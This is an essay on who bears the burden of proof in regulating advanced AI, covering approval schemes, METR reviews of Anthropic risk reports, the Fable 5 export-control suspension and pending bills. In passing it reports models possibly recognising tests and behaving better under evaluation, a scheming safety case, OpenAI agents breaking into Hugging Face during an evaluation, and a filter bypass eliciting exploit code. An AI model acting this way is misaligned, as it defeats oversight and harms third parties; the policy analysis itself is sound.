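Other proposals would have an agency approve models, as the FDA approves drugs. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's AI companies to Clark Stanley, who sold a "snake oil" liniment. Government chemists tested it in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley was fined $20. The government could punish him only after he had sold it, and the fine was too small to deter anyone.

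In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug". But the executive order that President Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary review, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and its review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

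OpenAI has since asked Congress for stricter rules, including independent assessment and mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates", which check whether a model behaves as intended before the company deploys it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI already applies such a gate to its Astra models before wider use inside the company. Senators have discussed a bill that would let the government block some unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers could still release models by default under such a bill, because the government would have to act to stop them.

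Some proposals would require testing before release but not approval. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined a plan for mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. Even the weak 1938 drug law let the FDA object before a drug went on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a full approval scheme for advanced AI, lists seven steps that governments should pursue before they try to approve models.

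### Does the rule amount to a ban?

The most common objection is that nobody knows how to demonstrate that an advanced model is safe, so requiring it would in effect ban such models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said methods for assessing these risks were too immature for good quantitative analysis. Bengio and colleagues still saw no robust, quantifiable assurances two years later. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2026 about two models whose release the US government had delayed or interrupted: "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release."

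Many supporters reply that they want only evidence at a stated level of confidence, not certainty. This is a good answer for common harms, because a developer can grade a large enough sample of its usage logs to reach that level. The answer is weaker for biological weapons or loss of control, where the final probability depends on guesses such as the 500 attackers in the safety case above. A developer can attach a confidence level to such a guess, but that level will mostly reflect someone's judgement.

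Another reply is that the science develops after the law requires it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This is partly right, but the FDA also benefited from advances in pharmacology and statistics that it didn't create, and legislatures can't schedule equivalent advances for AI.

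Some supporters accept the objection and say that a ban is then correct. This is consistent with the error-cost threshold described earlier, but the conclusion depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and what happens during the ban. A country acting alone would have to consider that its ban may not reduce the risk much if it stops a careful developer while a reckless one abroad goes ahead.

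A narrower proposal is to require proof only where good tests exist. Just Security suggests cybersecurity, because a model either exploits a software vulnerability or it doesn't, which makes it fairly easy to show that a model is dangerous. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of safety, since someone with better tools or more patience might get the same model to succeed. Such a benchmark is therefore more useful for deciding which models need a closer look, as the June order does, than for declaring them safe.

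### What drug approval relies on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) offers the most careful comparison with drugs. It defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and identifies several conditions that help it work for medicines.

| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it may then need a new assessment |
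| Known harms | Reviewers have standard measures of risks such as liver damage | Some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
| Visible testing | Companies must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people | Companies can test in private and may not document the results |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers make an unapproved drug hard to sell | A company may not announce a model, though large data centres are hard to hide |

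Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They also doubt that release is the right moment for approval. A failed drug sits on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model, so a regulator might need to approve large training runs too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a check at public release would not have covered that evaluation.

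They stress that this is not an "impossibility result". American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and the 1906 law let the government act only after a product was on sale. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter AI rules before they try to require approval. Some conditions have improved since 2024: New York and Illinois will soon make large developers register, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to models. Drug regulation did not need perfect conditions either. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

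Learning gradually is risky because the first clear lesson might be a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this risk, and it is a reason to start with stricter rules for the most dangerous abilities, even while the tests are poor.

### Large companies and small agencies

Requiring approval may also protect companies that are already ahead. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large firms can afford lawyers and withstand delays, while startups, universities and open-source developers can't. It adds that delaying an advanced model could slow progress across the economy, whereas delaying a drug affects the patients who need it.

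Limiting the rule to the most expensive or capable models would partly solve the first problem. A $5 million safety case would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model but more than triple the cost of a $2 million one. The limit would spare most small developers, at least until they can build equally dangerous models cheaply. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all. The concentration that critics fear might therefore make an agency's job easier. Stanciuc writes of OpenAI's request that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

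Delay is harder to avoid and depends on the agency's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every major release. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell put the number of US government bank examiners at more than 60,000. An agency that couldn't rerun a developer's tests would have to judge the safety case by its writing. It would probably approve weak cases that were well written and delay sound ones it didn't understand.

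### When only compliant developers choose to enter

An agency with limited access might try to make developers reveal what they know through their choices. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can design rules so that every compliant developer chooses to enter the market and every non-compliant one chooses to stay out. The regulator sees only test results, which depend partly on chance.

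Under one proposed scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to its test results. Suppose the fee is $10 million and a pass is worth $200 million. If a non-compliant model has at most a 5% chance of passing, its developer can expect to earn no more than $10 million before subtracting the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A compliant developer with a 90% chance of passing can expect $180 million. The test must therefore be strict enough to keep a non-compliant model's chance of passing at or below the fee divided by the largest possible reward, here 5%. The developer bears the burden of persuasion because its model is presumed non-compliant until the results show otherwise.

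The main theorem is that such a scheme exists if and only if the non-compliant results form a closed, convex set, which mathematicians call a credal set. "Convex" means that if two models fail the rule, any random mixture of them also fails. "Closed" means, roughly, that a model exactly on the limit counts as failing.

Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a model must give dangerous answers to fewer than 5% of questions about medicines and fewer than 5% of questions about poisons. Model A scores 0% and 8%, and model B scores 8% and 0%, so both fail. But a developer can pass without improving either model by sending each question to A or B at random, which gives a score of 4% on both topics.

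Changing the licence can't fix this. Under any given licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's. If the licence is worth $12 million to the mixture's developer, it must be worth at least $12 million to the developer of A or of B. That developer will pay the $10 million fee and enter, even though its model breaks the rule. A licence worth less than the fee to the developers of both A and B would keep them out, but it would also exclude the mixture's developer, which complies.

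A cautious regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as a failure. In this example, the two rates would have to total less than 5%. That stops the mixing, but it also excludes an honest developer with 3% on each. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a single weighted average, but then a good score on medicines could offset a bad one on poisons.

If rules put the burden of proof on providers, a checklist that looks fair may be impossible to enforce through incentives alone. The risk table in *Affirmative safety* has eight categories, each with its own limit, and a developer that exceeded any one of them would fail. Singh and colleagues show that incentives can fail to enforce such a combination even when they would work for each requirement separately. A regulator with access to the developer's systems has more options, since it could forbid random switching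 between failing models.

The theorem also assumes that developers respond rationally to the fee and that the tests measure what the regulator cares about. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its developer can pass the tests honestly and still release a dangerous model. For a catastrophe that should happen less than once in 100,000 years, there may be no relevant results to test.

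### What developers have shown so far

Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of whether a developer could meet a real burden of proof, because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them with access to unpublished material. The first was a pilot in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot report argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. Anthropic (2025) had shown METR the passages it removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate.

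Anthropic explained that it chose the title "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had achieved a level of risk fixed in advance. Affirmative safety would require that argument. The report's phrase "very low" also isn't a number, so a regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 couldn't tell whether the model was under that limit.

The next reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main worry was that the model might have recognised some tests as tests. The company's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. No developer can offer that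 evidence before release, though a limited release to a few thousand users, like the early phases of a drug trial, could supply some of it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The weakest step was a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

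If Anthropic had borne the burden of persuasion and METR had been the regulator, that submission would have failed, even though both believed the model was safe in this respect. The rule could still have been useful, because METR's recommendations included a larger survey with more detailed answers, which a company could carry out in weeks if it needed approval.

Better surveys won't fix every problem, because some evidence gets weaker as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to measure how much more they could do. The reviews also take time. METR published its reviews of two sections of the report on 20 October and 5 November,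 about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out, whereas the June executive order allows 30 days.

Other developers' arguments have had similar problems. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that one of its models was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Outside researchers who examined it raised important concerns. The developer also decides how to respond to such criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is.

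METR has tried another approach, in which the reviewer makes its own assessment instead of checking the developer's. This keeps a developer from choosing only the questions it can answer well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR cannot compel companies to take part, so it could assess only those that agreed.

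## Who must prove that an AI model should be blocked or withdrawn?

Developers can release AI models without approval, so a government that thinks a model is dangerous has to intervene to stop its release or use. The United States did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models the company had released three days earlier. The department didn't have to convince a judge first, and it published almost nothing about its reasons. Several proposals would make the government justify such an order. They differ most on whether the model stays available during the dispute.

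### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

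Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' finding led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

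At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order normally used to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Axios reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone.

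Anthropic said that night that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible bypass. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

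Over the next 18 days, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

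Much less is public about the government's side. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. The department never publicly identified a specific threat or published the criteria it had applied. The public's source for CAISI's verdict is Anthropic, which said the researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

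### What the bypass proved

Amazon's report was good evidence that people could get past one of Fable 5's filters, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, because Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry has narrow holes like this. Suppose testers find a minor bypass in 90% of models with a serious hole and 60% of models without one. If officials had put the chance of a serious hole at 1%, the report should have raised their estimate to only about 1.5%.

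Even a 1.5% chance of a serious hole might justify a short suspension. If the suspension costs $500 million and the hole would lead to $50 billion of damage, then under the error-cost formula the model should be suspended once the chance passes about 1%. But this assumes that the suspension would prevent the damage, which it wouldn't if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic's comparison with other models was therefore its best argument. The company reported that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely dangerous.

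However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do. Fable 5 had Mythos 5's abilities behind its filters, so officials had some reason to worry about what a more persistent attacker might reach. Anthropic answers that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests too, so a minor bypass reaches those before anything dangerous. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic's public account doesn't include the prompts or the number of attempts. Publishing them might help attackers, which is a good reason for an independent body to check the claim.

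Anthropic and the government each had information the other lacked. Anthropic had the model and most of the test results, but it didn't know the government's reasons. It could show that the technique in the report revealed nothing special, but it couldn't answer a concern that officials hadn't explained.

Critics outside the company mostly objected to the process. Adam Gleave of the research firm FAR.AI told Axios that "things feel very ad hoc". In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, calls the move "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies from these models. Others blamed Anthropic, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who pointed to "ridiculous fear mongering" by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two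 days before the order, Amodei had called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat to national security. His warnings may help explain why officials reacted so strongly, but they aren't evidence about the bypass.

### How a court order would have differed

Someone who asks a federal court to stop an activity before trial normally has to show that they will probably win the case and that, without the court's order, they will suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can act before hearing from the other side, but the applicant must swear to specific facts, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

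The Commerce Department didn't have to prove a defect, as the government must to force a vehicle recall through the courts. Anthropic also had no right to the prompt hearing that a drug company gets after an emergency suspension. In practice, Anthropic bore the burden of persuasion, because its models stayed offline until it satisfied officials who had published no standard.

The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The time limits seem sensible, but requiring ongoing harm seems too strict, because the government would have to wait for an attack to begin even if it had excellent evidence that one was coming.

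### Voluntary review and Anthropic's framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review of new models before release. It gave agencies until 1 August to design the review system, and the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the system would cover. The order places no burden of proof on anyone, because a developer can decline to take part.

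The Atlantic Council objects that companies can't plan around a standard they can't see. It also warns that they may stop sharing information with CAISI if the government can use what they disclose to shut down their models. Wagner described the same incentive to withhold information among chemical manufacturers.

Anthropic published a framework the same week it released Fable 5. Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates the research behind the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if outside assessments showed unacceptable risks, so the outside tester would supply the main evidence. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to keep state AI laws unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the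 power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, which gave it its own reasons to shape the rules.

### Asking a judge first

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

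Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds in California's SB 53, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The judge would sit in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

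The government would therefore bear the burdens of both production and persuasion. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. Unless the law set another standard, the department would presumably have to prove its case to the usual civil standard, more likely than not.

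It would have to prove a risk, not that a catastrophe would probably happen. Suppose the evidence convinces a judge that a model gives attackers a 2% chance of poisoning a city's water supply next month. The judge would still have to decide whether 2% is enough to block the model. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion don't help, because they describe how bad the harm must be, not how likely.

On the public evidence, the department would probably have lost the Fable 5 case under this rule. A few minor vulnerabilities that other models can also find fall far short of $1 billion in damage. The department might have done better with secret evidence, but it would have had to show that evidence to a judge.

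### Acting first and proving later

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. A June draft would have let state and federal attorneys general ask a court to block a model that an outside verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce act first:

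1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there isn't time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence supports the order".
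3. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that includes facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days and needs a new finding each time the Secretary renews it.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing but also decides the case, so the burden is a weaker protection than it would be before an independent judge. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, a lower standard than "more likely than not". When the case reaches court, the judge considers whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

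The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issues a final one. A model could therefore be offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable 5 suspension, before any judge considered the evidence.

Anthropic would still have been better off in some ways. It would have received the government's evidence, and the order would have had to state what would end it. The Secretary would have had 14 days to answer a request to lift the order.

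It's less clear how much the comparison with other models would have helped. One kind of catastrophic risk in the bill involves help with a weapon that "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that anyone can get the same help from GPT-5.5. But the bill's separate exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. That limit makes sense, because without it every developer could defend a dangerous model by pointing to its competitors' models.

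The Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

### The Senate negotiations

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes senators' discussions of a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Secretary of Commerce might also be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

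A developer would then have at least a burden of production, even if nobody had found anything wrong with its model. Whether it would also bear the burden of persuasion in court is unknown. Stan noted in mid-September that nobody had published a text, and the negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

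| Rule | Who must show what | Who decides | How convincing the evidence must be | The model in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June directive | Anthropic, in practice, that its safeguards were good enough | Commerce Department | Never published | Offline |
| June executive order | Nobody, because review is voluntary | The developer | None | Available if the developer chooses |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce, that there is an imminent risk above the thresholds | A federal judge | Presumably more likely than not | Available unless the judge blocks it |
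| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary, then a federal judge | "Adequate evidence", then a reasonable decision | Suspended or restricted |
| Senate talks | The developer, on request, that it takes reasonable precautions | Commerce, then a federal judge | Undecided | Undecided |

### Are the thresholds too high?

Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model. It would remove export controls as an emergency tool and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge must consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but is not similarly required to consider the harm from leaving it available. The judge would have to consider that danger when deciding whether the risk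 met the threshold. But Calvin is right that when the judge weighs blocking a model against leaving it available, the draft lists only the harm from blocking it.

The department would also have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. Putting the burden of persuasion on the government is reasonable if it can get the evidence, which was the Supreme Court's reasoning about parents in *Schaffer*. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to providing that access by letting Commerce see outside verifiers' unredacted reports and supporting materials, and order an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time.

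The word "imminent" may matter more than the number of victims. A model that can help design a biological weapon might be available for months before anyone misuses it, and a judge could find that no attack was imminent until it was too late to prevent one. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A court could read that definition to cover a danger that exists now, even if the attack is months away.

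Like SB 53, both bills would do little about more ordinary harm. The FRONTIER Act also counts only single incidents, so if 500 people died because a model gave each one bad medical advice in a separate conversation, their deaths wouldn't count. Courts and state consumer protection laws would have to deal with such harm.

Supporters of a high threshold can point to June, when a bypass that seems to have been minor led the government to withdraw a product used by a very large number of people. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

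### Evaluators paid by the developer

Under Anthropic's draft, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bot Mutiny reports that evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment might therefore have no duty to report it for another seven weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start instead when the verifier concludes that the risk exists.

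Anthropic's evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't prevent this. An evaluator that earns $3 million a year from a developer will still be paid this year if its report is damning, but it may lose next year's contract.

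The FRONTIER Act tries to counter that incentive by licensing verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier that had shown the government it was independent of the AI industry. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a comparison much like the one in the error-cost formula. A negative report wouldn't block the model, but a verifier that approved inadequate precautions could lose its licence.

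This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but only if someone else is likely to discover their mistakes. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune unless a victim can prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

Some critics want the government to do the testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would have scientists at the national laboratories test the most powerful models. The Washington Examiner article defends private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly favours licensing because the testing methods can change without a new law. These are good reasons to let several organisations try different tests, but not to let the developer choose its own examiner. The Commerce Department could assign a licensed verifier to each developer and bill the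 developer for the work.

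## What must an outside critic show before the developer has to answer?

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to see a developer's records, but an outside critic has no such right. She needs the records to support her accusation, but courts and regulators usually want some support before they make the developer hand anything over. In American federal courts, for example, a plaintiff generally can't use discovery until she has alleged enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the most useful facts may be in the defendant's files.

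The evidence an outside critic must offer before the developer has to answer is called a threshold showing. If courts and regulators demand too much evidence, developers can ignore true accusations, but if they demand too little, developers must spend time and money answering accusations that nobody has checked.

### How courts handle the problem

Cen and colleagues examined 13 lawsuits and groups of lawsuits over AI and older automated systems, including software that scored teachers in Houston, ranked job applicants and predicted how much care elderly patients would need. The companies and agencies that held the evidence resisted disclosure in two main ways. Some argued that the other side hadn't shown it needed the evidence, for instance because a general description of the system was enough. Others argued that even if the other side needed the evidence, disclosure would be too expensive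 or would expose trade secrets or users' private data.

A company can demand a justification for access that nobody can give without already having it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". They chose their 13 cases partly from news reports and a casebook, so the cases don't show how often this happens in AI lawsuits generally.

TrueAllele is a program that estimates how likely it is that a particular person's DNA is present in a mixed sample. Defendants in criminal cases have asked for its source code so that their experts can look for errors. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over the code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The courts applied different rules for admitting scientific evidence, but most refused under each rule.

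In two of these cases, appeal courts assessed the existing evidence differently and reached opposite decisions about disclosing TrueAllele's code. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court overturned a disclosure order, reasoning that the defence could understand the program's method from patents and published articles, and that existing studies supported its reliability. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, noting that the developer or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that none of the evidence showed whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

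Pickett's lawyers also had evidence about another program, FST, which used the same general method as TrueAllele. An audit of FST's code had found that the program left out some of the DNA data, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have learned this from the program's documentation. The lawyers could therefore show that such programs can contain errors that are invisible from outside, although they couldn't show that TrueAllele contained one. All three successful requests for TrueAllele's code relied on this kind of argument.

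A critic of an AI company could argue similarly from Anthropic's disclosure that its biological-weapon filters had been off for contractors. Someone testing the public chatbot would never have found that gap. But a critic can argue this way only after someone has disclosed information. The FST audit was possible only because a court in another case had ordered the release of the code.

### Exchanging one kind of access for another

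Cen and colleagues identify seven things an AI developer usually has and its opponent lacks. The table applies them to the critic who has collected 40 examples of dangerous advice.

| Kind of access | The critic | The developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Can question the current version | Can run the current version and any older ones it kept |
| Data | None | The data it used to train and test the model |
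| Documentation | Whatever the company publishes | Design decisions and internal test reports |
| Usage logs | 40 conversations | Every conversation it has stored |
| Expertise | Perhaps one paid expert | The engineers who built the model |
| Computing power | Enough for a few thousand questions | Enough for millions |
| Infrastructure | Ordinary software | Tools for searching and grading conversations |

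Their most useful observation is that one kind of access can often replace another. A critic might learn as much from questioning the right version of the model thousands of times, or from a random sample of the logs, as from the most secret items, such as the model's weights or source code. Lawyers tend to fight over the secret items, but either alternative would be less risky for the developer to provide.

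The replacement has to be good enough to test the particular claim. In the Houston case, the teachers' expert saw part of the source code but couldn't reproduce a single teacher's score, because each score depended on data about students and teachers across the district and the state. In *The New York Times v. Microsoft*, OpenAI gave newspapers two virtual machines on which to search its training data for their articles. The newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching when their results on one machine were lost, and each side blamed the other.

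In December 2025 the court in that case ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The order concerned copyright, but researchers could also use a sample of that size to answer many questions about safety. If a model gave dangerous advice once in a million conversations, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two.

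Access can also reveal that the evidence doesn't exist. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a court gave people with disabilities full access to the formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets. They also asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias, and learned that the state had never run any.

### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use to settle these disputes. The test must start from a legal claim, and the critic has none as long as the model hasn't harmed her. Suppose, then, that the developer advertised that its model gives dangerous medical advice less than once in a million conversations. The critic bought a subscription because of this and is now suing for false advertising.

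The judge first compares the evidence available to each side. The critic's request fails if she could already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has. Her 40 examples can't establish a rate, but the developer's usage logs could, so her request passes this test.

The judge then weighs the benefit of the requested access against its risk. The benefit is roughly what the critic would have to spend to get equivalent access by herself. The risk is what the developer might lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it. The judge makes the same comparison for a baseline, which is the least access that would let her reproduce the basic elements of her claim. Her request passes if

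requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk.

Here, a sensible baseline would be a random sample of anonymised conversations about medicine. With some invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Request | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample of conversations (baseline) | $4 million | $200,000 | 20 | Passes |
| Sample and internal test reports | $6 million | $250,000 | 24 | Passes |
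| Model weights | $300 million | $200 million | 1.5 | Fails |

Finally, the developer can offer an alternative, as long as it is equally useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio. For example, it might propose that a neutral expert grade the sample on the developer's computers. This would be unacceptable if the developer chose the conversations, but probably acceptable if the expert drew the sample and the critic could challenge the definition of "dangerous". A developer that refuses all access could agree to let the court draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against the developer on the point in dispute.

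The test gives judges a better question than whether the evidence is a trade secret, but changing one estimate can reverse its result. The $200 million risk in the table assumes a 5% chance of a leak that would cost $4 billion. If the judge thought the chance was 0.25%, the risk would be $10 million and the ratio 30, so the request for the weights would pass. Yet the critic would learn very little from the weights about how often users get dangerous advice. They look valuable only because training a similar model would be expensive. Cen and colleagues rely on the final step to correct such mistakes, since the developer could offer the sample instead.

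A more serious problem is that the first step can reward the developer's ignorance. Suppose the critic claimed that months of using the chatbot worsened people's depression. If the developer had never studied this and its logs couldn't show whether it was true, the critic would fail this step because the developer couldn't prove the claim either.

### Petitions that require an official answer

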